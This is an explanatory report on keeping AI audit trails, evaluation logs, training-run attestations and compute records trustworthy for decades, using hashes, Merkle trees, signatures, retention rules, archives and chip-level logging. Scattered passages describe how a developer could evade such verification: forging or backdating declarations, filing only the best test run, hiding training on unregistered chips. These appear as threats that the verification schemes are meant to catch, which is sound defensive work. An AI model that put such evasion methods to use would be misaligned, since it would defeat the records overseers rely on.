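# Keeping AI audit trails and compute records trustworthy for decades

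## What an AI record has to prove, and the tools for proving it

An audit trail for an AI system is an ordered record of what people did to the system and what the system did, in a form that others can check later. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add that it should tie technical facts, such as data versions and test results, to the people who approved them. A compute record lists only which chips ran which work, when and for how long. AI companies already keep both kinds of record for debugging and billing, but the wish to use them as evidence is newer. Regulators want to know how a developer tested a model before releasing it, and states would want a way to check on each other if they ever agreed to limit AI development.

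Such evidence may have to last for decades. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, puts the retention period for audit logs in fields like medicine and finance at 10 to 30 years. By the end of such a period, few of today's AI chips will still be running, some of the companies will have closed, and some of the cryptography (the mathematics that protects data against forgery and snooping) will be obsolete. The party that checks a claim, called the verifier, may never have contact with the party that made it, called the prover.

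### Four kinds of record

An evaluation log is the record of a test. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a proposed common format for test results, has fields for who ran the test, which model they tested, the settings used to generate its answers, how the testers computed the score and, where available, each individual output. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), produces similar logs. According to UK AISI's *eval logs*, each one holds a status, the task and model, the plan of the test, and every sample with its input and output. The samples matter most to someone reading the log years later, who can mark them again by a different standard, which would be impossible with only a score of 71%. A court might want to do that in 2050 if it had to decide whether a developer knew of a hazard when it released a model. Much shorter gaps already cause trouble. Ojewale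 and colleagues imagine a bank investigating its mortgage chatbot some months after launch, and note that in many real deployments the facts it would need are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

A training-run attestation is a statement about how a developer made a model, covering its size, data, code, settings and total computation. In a stricter sense, an attestation is a statement about the hardware and software running at the time, signed with a key inside a chip, and it can support the developer's own statement. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and influential proposal for checking compliance with rules on AI training, would have the developer store a transcript of every large run, containing the training data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights,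 its internal numbers, saved during training). Ojewale and colleagues would also record the source and licence of each part of the data, and any approvals or waivers. Decades later, copyright holders could still dispute the developer's statement, as could a foreign government that suspects the run was larger than the developer admitted.

The basic tool for compute records is a registry. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes one that gives each AI chip a unique identifier and lists its current owner and perhaps its location. Records of what the chips did are separate and more sensitive. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a declaration of ownership reveals relatively little, whereas a declaration of use would contain model weights and algorithms, an AI company's core assets. An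 export-control agency tracing old shipments might consult the registry, while anyone who suspects a secret training run would need the record of use.

Treaty data would consist of the same material once states share it with each other or with inspectors, plus whatever the inspectors measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names three purposes for it, which are locating AI computers, confirming that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that model evaluations are authentic. Such data is still mostly hypothetical. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and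 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither announcement establishes an exchange of records that a later inspector could check. If states do start exchanging records, the most likely challenger is a successor government, perhaps during a crisis, that thinks the other side deceived its predecessor.

### An invented case: a 2026 declaration, questioned in 2051

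In a hypothetical case, a developer declares in 2026 that it trained a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learned from), and that the training run used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In 2051 a verifier questions the declaration.

The verifier can do one thing at once, with no cryptography at all. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about six operations per parameter per token, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token:

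6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

That is less than a fifth of the declared ceiling, so the figures are consistent. This is weak evidence, since anyone inventing a declaration would have done the same calculation, but it does show how large a lie would have to be. To exceed 10^26 operations with a model of this size, the developer would have needed about 83 trillion training tokens, or much more further training that the declaration omits.

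### Five different claims

"Is this record genuine?" is really several questions, and an archive can have an excellent answer to one and nothing for the others.

| The claim | What the verifier wants to know in 2051 |
|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Are these, digit for digit, the figures in the original declaration? |
| A named party made it | Did this developer issue it, or somebody using the developer's name? |
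| It existed by a certain date | Did this text exist in 2026, or did someone write it in 2049? |
| Nothing is missing | Did the developer do other training that it never declared? |
| It was true when made | Did the run in fact use less than 10^26 operations? |

A record can easily satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others. A declaration forged in 2049 may have remained unaltered ever since. A developer may sign and date a false record. A true record may have no support beyond a file on somebody's hard drive. The release notes for UK AISI's Inspect mention recomputing, editing and recovering logs as ordinary functions. This is sensible for researchers, but it means that a log file alone gives no reason to think it is in its original state.

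Cryptography deals with whether a record is unaltered, who issued it and when it existed, because these are facts about a string of bits and who held it. It can help reveal a missing item only if that item was once recorded. No calculation on the declaration can show whether it was true, because that depends on what happened in a data centre in 2026.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a one-line declaration or a whole library. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing "15 trillion" to "16 trillion" in the input gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct two different inputs with the same hash. This assurance rests on many clever people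 having failed to find a method, so it is weaker over 25 years than it sounds.

The verifier in 2051 hashes the declaration and compares the result with the hash from 2026. This comparison is reliable only if the old hash was kept where the developer could not alter it, because a developer who stores the record and the hash in the same folder can replace both.

Publishing the hash solves that and makes it a commitment, a value that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing companies that sell access to language models, the company first publishes a hash of its model while keeping the model secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes using commitments between states. The prover's hardware produces them as it works. Later, inside a data centre that both sides guard, the commitments show whether the prover has brought the true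 data from the original computation.

The declaration in the invented case contains only a few plausible numbers, so an outsider could hash every likely combination until one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the record before hashing, as *MemMark* (2026), a scheme for tracing the decisions of AI agents, does. The developer then has to keep the random number as carefully as the record, because without it nobody can show that the record matches the commitment. A commitment also doesn't preserve the data behind it, and if those data are lost, the hash proves little more than that something existed. *OVIG* (2026), which uses commitments to check AI training, therefore has to assume explicitly that the provider keeps the underlying evidence available.

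### A Merkle tree with eight records

A developer with thousands of records can use a Merkle tree to combine their hashes into one and publish only that. Suppose the developer in the invented case files eight records: the declaration (r1), a list of the training data (r2), the code and settings (r3), two checkpoints (r4 and r5), the log of chip use (r6), an evaluation log (r7) and the approval for release (r8).

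```
                           root
             ┌───────────────┴───────────────┐
           h1234                           h5678
     ┌───────┴───────┐               ┌───────┴───────┐
    h12             h34             h56             h78
 ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐
 h1      h2      h3      h4      h5      h6      h7      h8
 |       |       |       |       |       |       |       |
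 r1      r2      r3      r4      r5      r6      r7      r8
```

The developer hashes each record to get h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring hashes in pairs, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes every hash on the path from it to the root. Publishing the 32-byte root in 2026 commits the developer to the contents of all eight records.

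In 2051 the verifier asks only for the chip-use log, r6. The developer hands it over with three hashes, h5, h78 and h1234, which make up the inclusion proof. The verifier computes h6 from the log, then combines h6 with h5 to get h56, h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h5678 with h1234. If the result equals the published root, the log was among the records used to compute that root in 2026. The developer does not have to show its code or its checkpoints.

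The proof grows very slowly with the size of the archive. Kao estimates that a system running a thousand AI jobs a day accumulates between one and ten million records in a decade, and for ten million the proof takes 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. *MemMark* stores each record's proof when the record is sealed, so a surviving record remains checkable even if much of the surrounding log is lost. This seems a good practice for any archive that expects to lose records. None of this is new or specific to AI. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a log for the decisions of AI safety filters, makes the same point and cites Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording website certificates, as the established model.

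### Signatures, certificate chains and trust anchors

A hash doesn't show who created a record, so the developer also needs a digital signature. The signer has two linked numbers, a secret key to guard and a public key that anyone may have, and computes the signature from the record's hash and the secret key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the record, and the check fails if even one digit has changed. Signatures are small enough to attach to every record. The format in Kao's deployed system puts eight hashes (of the job, model, code, input, output, policy, hardware environment and previous record) under one signature, for a total of 320 bytes.

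The check shows only that somebody with the secret key signed this record. A certificate links the key to the developer. In it, another organisation, called a certificate authority, signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given party for a given period. The authority's own key also needs vouching for, usually through a certificate from a more senior authority. The resulting chain might run from the declaration to the developer's key, then to an issuing authority, then to a root authority. It ends at a trust anchor, which is a public key, or sometimes a published value such as a Merkle root, that the verifier accepts without further proof. Any doubt about the anchor applies to everything below it in the chain. In 2051 the verifier will need a reliable copy of an anchor from 2026 and some reason to believe that its owner behaved well.

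*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a chain of this kind for grant applications scored by an AI model. A processor signs the result, and an outsider can check that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the approved model and instructions were in place, that the output is unchanged, that the scored file matches the submitted one, and that a trusted authority's timestamp predates any dispute. The timestamp is evidence that data existed no later than a stated time, and it has to come from someone other than the signer, who could write any date. These checks don't show whether the score is sound.

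### Missing records and false ones

Cryptography helps against some omissions. Once the developer has published the root, it cannot drop r6 from the set undetected. Linking each record to the previous one, as in Kao's format, exposes deletions from the middle of the log. A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. A transparency log guards against this by using a public list that can only grow and independent witnesses who sign its state. The system in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* has neither a public service nor witnesses, so the paper describes it as a local evidence mechanism.

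None of these methods can reveal activity that nobody recorded. Harack and colleagues note that a state can easily show that something exists, but can show that something does not exist only with great effort. They suggest starting from declared sites and activities, searching separately for inconsistencies, and exploiting the fact that computing power is finite. To apply the last idea to the invented case, suppose a registry shows that the developer's chips could have performed at most 4 × 10^26 operations in the period, and the verifier has confirmed that 3.5 × 10^26 went to other work. At most 5 × 10^25 remains for the disputed run, including any part the developer did not disclose, so the ceiling of 10^26 holds. This argument fails if the developer used chips outside the registry, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can rent capacity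 in other jurisdictions.

Proving that a record is true is harder still, because a signature on a false number is still valid. Cryptography can stop a provider from changing a false record later. In *OVIG*, the provider commits to its evidence for the whole run before anyone randomly picks the intervals to check, so a cheating provider has to prepare consistent false evidence for all of them in advance. Checking that evidence requires going back to the computation. Shavit would have the two parties retrain from the stored transcript and compare the result with snapshots that the chips had logged. That design looks back over "the past few months", with the hardware still in place, whereas a verifier in 2051 could be checking a run from decades earlier without the original hardware.

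Baker and colleagues also caution that even a true and complete record showing that a run stayed under some number of operations does not prove that the limit was sensible or that a model below it was safe.

### What changes in twenty-five years

All the tools above work well on the day of signing, but secret keys can leak later. Whoever obtains the developer's 2026 key can sign a new declaration in 2049 and date it 2026, and a verifier cannot distinguish it from a genuine 2026 declaration by checking the signature. Certificates also expire, often within a few years. A signature made before expiry is still genuine, but the verifier then needs independent evidence that it was made while the certificate was valid.

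Cryptographic algorithms also weaken over time. Kao worries about a "harvest-now, forge-later" attack, in which someone copies today's logs and waits for a quantum computer that can break their signatures. Harack and colleagues expect that individual algorithms will need replacing and that this will cost little compared with the AI systems themselves. That is probably right for new records, but someone has to renew the protection on old ones by adding a new layer before the existing one fails.

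When someone checks an old record, often nobody will be left to vouch for it. The developer may have closed, the certificate authority may have stopped answering queries, and the chip maker may have taken down the pages that held its certificates. The file itself may also be hard to read. Inspect's default log format is a compact binary format, according to UK AISI's *inspect log*. The software can also convert logs to plain text, but a reader in 2051 would need either a text copy or a working version of the software.

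Ordinary record-keeping is weakest against the owner of the record. Shavit assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party holds its secret key legitimately and can sign a second, more convenient declaration at any time, or disown the first by claiming that a thief had the key. Kao's security proofs assume that the signing key sits in a trusted environment. That assumption is reasonable against an outside thief but much less so when the developer runs the environment. The verifier's best protection against the owner is a copy of the 2026 hash that someone else has held since 2026.

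## Deciding what to keep, for how long and in whose hands

Somebody has to keep the declaration, the logs and the outside copy of the hash for 25 years, along with whatever a stranger would need to understand them. The law covers only the first part of that period and a small share of the material.

### Retention periods in law

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which serve sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) or form part of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). *Article 18* requires the company that provides such a system to keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market. The minimum for the system's automatic logs is only six months. It applies to providers under *Article 19* and to deployers, the organisations that use the system, under *Article 26*,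 even though *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events over its whole lifetime.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment did not change the retention periods. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer's hiring tool from 2026 may therefore never fall under Article 18.

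A general-purpose model, like the one in the invented case, comes under different rules. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) promise to keep their model documentation for 10 years after release. For the most capable models, this includes descriptions of the evaluations and their results. Developers need to keep records of serious incidents for only five years.

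The American laws are narrower. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act now has the same rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The earlier version was stricter. According to the National Law Review, it required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. For a model deployed for four years, the amendment therefore shortened the retention period from nine years to five.

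| Rule | What the company must keep | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | 10 years after it goes on the market | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of a high-risk system | 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Documentation of a general-purpose model | 10 years after release | August 2025 |
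| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Records of serious incidents | 5 years | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted text of published safety documents | 5 years | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Unredacted text of published safety documents | 5 years | January 2027 |

*New York's starting date is from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).*

If the developer in the invented case had signed the EU code, its duty to keep records would end in 2036. Its American duties would end in the early 2030s. The verifier, arriving in 2051, would be relying on records that the developer had been free to delete for 15 years.

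The short retention periods make sense for a regulator. Under the European Union's July amendment, the AI Office, which supervises many systems built on general-purpose models, loses its power to impose fines five years after an infringement ends, so it would have little use for a 20-year-old log. A foreign government or a court hearing a claim about slow-developing harm might find such a log very useful, but these laws were not written with them in mind.

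The EU AI Act requires each member state to decide how Article 18 documents will stay available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes within the 10-year retention period. This could produce 27 different arrangements, and the duty ends when the retention period does.

### Keeping the model itself

An evaluation log is much harder to check once nobody can run the model. Suppose the log in the invented case records 500 dangerous requests, of which the model answered three. A verifier with only the log can grade the 500 responses again, but can't establish whether this model produced them or whether the testers ran the test ten times and filed the best result. With the weights, the verifier could run the same 500 requests again. Some variation is normal because models' output is usually partly random, but if the rerun produced 30 dangerous answers instead of three, chance would not plausibly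 explain the difference.

Outside researchers usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, and that access doesn't last long. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut off the first version of GPT-4 in March 2026, about three years after its release. The company scheduled the first version of GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. For an outsider who wants to repeat a published test, losing access has much the same effect as deleting the weights, even if the developer keeps them.

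Anthropic has made the most extensive public commitment to preservation. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released or used significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. It will also keep a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model. Its reasons were users' attachment to old models, research, safety, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It did not cite the need for evidence in future disputes, though the commitment helps with that too.

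Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes an exception to the promise for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete, and says the company will try to find a way to preserve the weights if it ceases to exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had objected that the original pledge lasted only as long as the company, and suggested a commitment to let others take custody. That seems right, and naming a successor would be a stronger commitment than promising to try. The promise also covers only finished models, while the kind of check Shavit proposed for training runs needs the intermediate checkpoints and the training data.

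Preserving weights costs far less than keeping a model in service. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the cost of public access rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising the same for other models. A verifier would need only a few days of access to a stored copy to rerun a test.

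### What to store beside the record

Libraries and space agencies have thought about these questions for longer than AI companies have, and they share a framework called the Open Archival Information System (OAIS). An international committee of space agencies developed it, and it later became the standard ISO 14721. Under OAIS, an archive stores each file in a package with the information a reader needs to interpret it and details of its identity, origin, context, integrity and access rights. The archive also has to name its "designated community", the people it expects to serve, and keep track of what it can assume they know.

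For an AI evaluation log, a sensible choice of community would be competent programmers who have never seen the evaluation software. The package would then need roughly the following.

| Stored with the log | What the verifier cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, and a hash of them inside the log | Repeat the test, or tell whether the surviving weights are the ones tested |
| The evaluation software and everything it depends on, in the exact versions | Reconstruct how it built the prompts and computed the scores |
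| The marking model, if an AI graded the answers | Repeat the grading |
| A description of the file format, and a plain-text copy | Read the file |
| The signer's public key and certificate chain | Check who signed |
| Revocation lists from around the time of signing | Find out whether the authority had already cancelled the certificate |

Many evaluations use a second AI model to grade the first, and this second model is easy to forget when deciding what to keep. It often comes from another company, which will retire it on its own schedule.

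Revocation lists are the records most easily lost. A certificate authority publishes them to identify certificates it has cancelled early, for instance because a key was stolen. Under the usual internet rules, it can remove a certificate from the list soon after the certificate's normal expiry date, so the 2026 list will exist in 2051 only if somebody saved it.

Model checkpoints have their own format problems. A checkpoint saved as a Python "pickle", long the default in the PyTorch software, won't load unless the program code it refers to is present. Large training runs often split a checkpoint into thousands of files whose layout depends on how the chips were arranged. A verifier in 2051 could therefore find that all the hashes match and still be unable to load the model.

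Something like this happened to the BBC's Domesday Project, a survey of British life published in 1986 on special laser discs. Within about 15 years hardly any machine could read them, and in 2002 researchers had to write software that imitated the original computer. The researchers still had working players and people who remembered the system, which a verifier in 2051 may not have.

A readable file can also lack the information that later users need. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers ran tests on models, to close on 30 November 2026. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the user cboisen was looking for a way to export an evaluation in runnable form and could find only a download of results. A reply explained that the results file lacks the information needed to run the evaluation again.

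### Missing records and closed archives

Records can disappear without anyone noticing. In November 2025 OpenAI split an internal service into smaller ones and left a setting out of one of them. As a result, the logs that tell customers who has created keys, added users or changed permissions on their accounts stopped recording 18 kinds of event. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alarm for a drop in the number of entries. It opened an investigation on 19 February 2026, after customers complained, and fixed the fault in a little over two hours. It then rebuilt some of the missing entries from other databases, but could not recover the details of who had performed each action.

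These were account logs, but the same failure could easily affect records of AI tests. No signature or Merkle tree would have helped, because the system never wrote the entries. A count of expected entries would have revealed the gap much sooner. OpenAI has since added such a count and advised affected customers to consult their own records for the missing period.

Neptune was an experiment tracker, a service where AI developers stored the settings and measurements of their training runs. Neptune claimed more than 60,000 users on its website, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and had worked with OpenAI on tools for comparing thousands of runs. OpenAI agreed to buy the company in December 2025, and the hosted service closed on 6 March 2026. Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* states that all the data stored there was permanently deleted, including runs, parameters, logs and uploaded files.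 Customers had been able to export their data, although Neptune warned that this could take days to weeks.

Neptune was not failing when a larger company bought it, and the archive was incidental to the deal. Someone investigating a 2024 training run may now find that the evidence was in a tracker like Neptune, and that the employee who could have exported it had left.

Research data gives a rough idea of how quickly records disappear when nobody in particular is responsible for them. For *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age*, Vines and colleagues (2014) requested the data behind 516 biology papers. The odds that a dataset still existed fell by 17% with each year of the paper's age. At that rate, the odds after 25 years would be about 1% of what they were at the start (0.83^25 ≈ 0.0095), so a dataset with a 95% chance of being available at first would end with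 a chance of about 16%. AI companies have more money than biologists and may do better, but the main obstacles in the study were out-of-date email addresses and obsolete storage devices, which money alone doesn't prevent.

### Copies, checks and costs

The standard defence is to keep several copies and compare them regularly. If each copy has a 1% chance of being lost or damaged in any year, a single copy has a 78% chance of lasting 25 years. Three independent copies that nobody checks have about a 1.1% chance of all being lost in that time. If someone checks them every year and replaces any bad one, the record is lost only if all three fail in the same year, and the chance of that happening within 25 years is about 1 in 40,000.

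Checks have to compare hashes, because damaged files often look normal. A 2007 study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, tested about 33,700 stored files against their checksums (short values much like hashes). It found 22 that no longer matched, or about one in 1,500, although no disk had reported an error.

LOCKSS, short for Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe, automates these comparisons for libraries. Each library holds its own copy of a journal, and its computer periodically polls a random sample of the others on what the contents should hash to. If the vote goes against its copy by a wide margin, the computer fetches a fresh one. A close vote triggers an alarm, since ordinary decay rarely damages many copies in the same way and an attack might. The designers made voting slow so that someone who takes over a few machines can't quickly rewrite the copies on the rest. They also avoided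 long-lived secret keys because they didn't expect such keys to stay secret for decades. The design suits AI records well, though its track record is in libraries.

The calculation above depends on the copies being independent. Three copies in one company's cloud account are not independent, because they share an owner, a password and a billing department. Keeping ten copies would not have changed the outcome for Neptune. For the developer in the invented case, keeping one copy in-house, one with a university or national archive and one with an auditor in another country would be much safer than keeping five in the same cloud.

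Storage itself is cheap. The cheapest commercial archive services charge about $1 per terabyte per month. At a constant price, and for one copy over 25 years, the invented case works out as follows:

- The final weights take about 0.4 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter, and cost about $120.
- The training text takes about 60 terabytes, at four bytes per token, and costs about $18,000.
- A thousand full checkpoints, at perhaps three terabytes each because they include the training software's working data, cost about $900,000.

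Cost is therefore no excuse for a company to lose its final weights, but it is a reason to consider whether to keep every checkpoint. Labour adds to these figures. David Rosenthal, a founder of LOCKSS, summarises past studies of digital archives as showing that about half the lifetime cost goes on taking material in, a third on preserving it and a sixth on providing access. The largest share of the work therefore comes at the beginning, when the developer still employs people who understand the files.

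### Records that the law wants deleted

Evaluation logs and training data often contain personal information, which European privacy law allows a company to keep only as long as it has a good reason. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum for logs as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A cautious company may well delete its logs soon after six months, so a minimum meant to preserve evidence could become the usual point at which companies destroy it. Privacy law allows longer storage for archiving in the public interest, but a company worried about liability has little reason to rely on that exception.

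The European Union's July amendment lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to test a high-risk system for bias. Providers must record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias, and they may not pass it to anyone else. A verifier who later doubts the bias test will find the provider's reason for using the data but not the data itself, and no outside custodian could lawfully have kept a copy.

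Regulators can require companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial-recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. Courts sometimes require companies to keep data they would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had asked it to erase. OpenAI's general duty to preserve them lasted until September.

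Commitments ease the conflict a little. If a company hashed a record together with a long random number, it can delete both and leave only the hash in the archive. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority accepted roughly this approach, because nobody can then work out what the hash referred to. The rest of the Merkle tree stays valid, and the verifier can see that a record once stood in that position. The verifier needs other evidence to tell whether the law required the deletion or it merely suited the company, so the company should sign and keep a note of what it deleted and why.

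### Secrets that have to last

Records containing trade secrets or dangerous material should survive, but almost nobody should read them. The simplest solution is for the developer to keep the record and deposit only a commitment to it with an outside archive. This reveals nothing and costs almost nothing. But the developer could still lose an embarrassing file, by accident or on purpose, and the verifier in 2051 would be unable to tell which.

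The developer could instead deposit the whole record in encrypted form and leave the key with someone else. This keeps the record available if the developer closes or changes its mind, but the encryption then has to remain unbroken for as long as the contents must stay secret. That may be only a few years for the weights of a 2026 model, which could be commercially worthless by then, but test answers about making a pathogen would still be dangerous in 2051.

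Old encryption can't be renewed the way old signatures can. If an encryption scheme is weakening, the archive can encrypt the file again, but anyone who copied the earlier version can keep it until they can break the old encryption.

Secret sharing avoids the problem because its security doesn't depend on a mathematical puzzle being hard to solve. Adi Shamir published the best-known version in 1979. To share the number 42 among three custodians so that any two can recover it, the developer picks a random number, say 17, and computes 42 + 17x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The shares are 59, 76 and 93. Any two of them determine the line and so reveal its value at x = 0, which is 42. A single share is compatible with every possible secret from 0 to 100, so it reveals nothing about the secret, even to someone with a quantum computer. Real systems use much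 larger numbers and can require, for example, three custodians out of five.

A thief could still steal the custodians' shares one at a time over 25 years. To guard against this, the custodians periodically refresh their shares by adding a new random line that starts at zero. With 30x added, the shares in the example become 89, 35 and 82, and the secret is still 42. A thief who stole 59 from the first custodian before the refresh and 35 from the second afterwards would compute 83 instead of 42.

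Organisations already use splitting of this kind for small, valuable secrets. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has divided the means of restoring its most important key among seven people, any five of whom can restore it together. Researchers have also built prototypes for whole archives, including LINCOS, a Japanese and German system designed with medical records in mind. AI developers don't appear to have adopted splitting for their records.

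Each share of a split record is as large as the original, so five shares of the weights take five times the space. Recovering the record also requires more custodians to survive. If each of five institutions has a 75% chance of lasting until 2051, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of five ordinary copies remains. If recovery needs three of five shares, the chance falls to about 90%, unless the surviving institutions issue new shares whenever one closes.

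## Capturing evaluation, training and compute records at the source

Custodians can protect a record only after they receive it. If the developer in the invented case entered the wrong number of tokens in 2026, or its software crashed before writing an entry, later signatures and copies will preserve the error or the gap. The verifier in 2051 therefore has to know how the record was made and whether the developer could have interfered at that point.

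The published methods differ mainly in where the recording happens. Evaluation logs and most compute records come from the developer's own software. Shavit proposes having the chips do the recording, and some newer designs put recording equipment on the data centre's cables. The developer has less influence over outside equipment, but it gives less information about what a computation was for.

### Evaluation logs and the moment of writing

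Current evaluation logs are detailed. Besides the samples and settings, an Inspect log records the versions of the evaluation code and main software packages, the number of tokens used, and a transcript of each sample, including any tool calls. It also records whether the run finished, failed or stopped early. But neither this format nor *Every Eval Ever* shows that a log is the first version, or the only one.

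Logs of an AI system's decisions in daily use can record much less. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, from August 2026, describes a prototype that checks each request against a written policy and logs the decision. Each entry contains selected details, a sequence number, a hash of the policy's exact text and a commitment to the request, but not the prompt. A reader in 2051 could confirm which policy applied, but would need to get the prompt elsewhere to judge whether the decision was right. The software also accepts the time, model and user reported by the caller without checking them.

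The study focuses on when a system can truthfully report that an entry exists. A program normally passes data to the operating system, which may hold it in memory before writing it to disk. If the power fails before the write, the entry is lost, although the AI system may already have acted on the decision it recorded. The prototype answers each request with a signed receipt that shows whether the entry had reached the disk. Waiting for the disk slows the system considerably, as measurements on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel workers show.

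| What happens before the reply | Typical delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.001 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| Signed record, perhaps still in memory | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, confirmed on disk | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

More workers didn't help, because the software writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. With a single worker the delay was about 4 milliseconds, so confirming each result of a 500-question evaluation would add only about two seconds. With so short a delay, there is little excuse for leaving test results in memory. But 242 requests per second is only about 21 million a day, which may be too few for a busy chatbot. Its operator may reasonably choose the faster mode, and the receipts will at least record that choice.

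After a crash, the prototype discards an incomplete final entry but refuses to open a log in which any complete entry is corrupt or any entry number is missing. Checking 100,000 entries on reopening took two-thirds of a second. If a write fails, the software stops, because continuing with the next number would leave a gap that looks like a deletion. All this works only if the disk has stored what it reported storing. The tests listed in the paper use damaged log files, and none cuts the power to a real machine. According to the paper, its predecessor reported performance figures that the released software did not reproduce, which is a reason to be careful with speed claims for audit logs that nobody has tested independently.

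### Training transcripts and weight snapshots

A developer could falsify its own training transcript, so in 2023 Shavit proposed having the chips produce evidence that the transcript would have to match. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work, copy the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage and compute a hash of the copy. The timing would be random because a developer that knew the schedule could make sure the chip held innocent weights at those moments. Each chip holds only a slice of a large model, but even a slice contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on the data, the settings and the order of training. A different run would therefore be very unlikely to produce the same slice.

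Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes and require a transcript that accounts for each hash. The sample can be small. In Shavit's example, a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that spent a month on a run has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from it (1 − e^−3 ≈ 0.95). If the run used 7,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip would have about a 6.7% chance of holding evidence of it, and inspecting 34 chips would expose the run about 90% of the time. Shavit calculated that catching runs of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

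The chip could keep each hash in permanent memory, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. Shavit suggests storing hashes on the chip for data centres with no outside connection. The choice matters for an archive because a hash stored only on a chip will probably be lost when the chip is scrapped. The verifier in 2051 would want the server's list, the inspectors' reports and the transcript.

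Shavit presented this as a design with open problems, and it still seems to be one. In 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated logging by the chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away. The firmware can't easily distinguish training from the climate models and other scientific work that AI chips also run. Shavit accepted that some chips would need an exemption until somebody solved this. Many older chips also lack the security features the scheme needs.

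Several later methods need no special firmware. The trainer's software commits to the state of the model, and an outsider re-runs a few segments of the training to check it. *OVIG* has the provider save states at regular intervals and publish Merkle roots once training is over, so the provider can change its records until then. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning research, requires a root at the end of every epoch, usually one pass through the training data. The root goes on a public ledger, and a random number generated afterwards determines which segments the verifier will check. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the rest.

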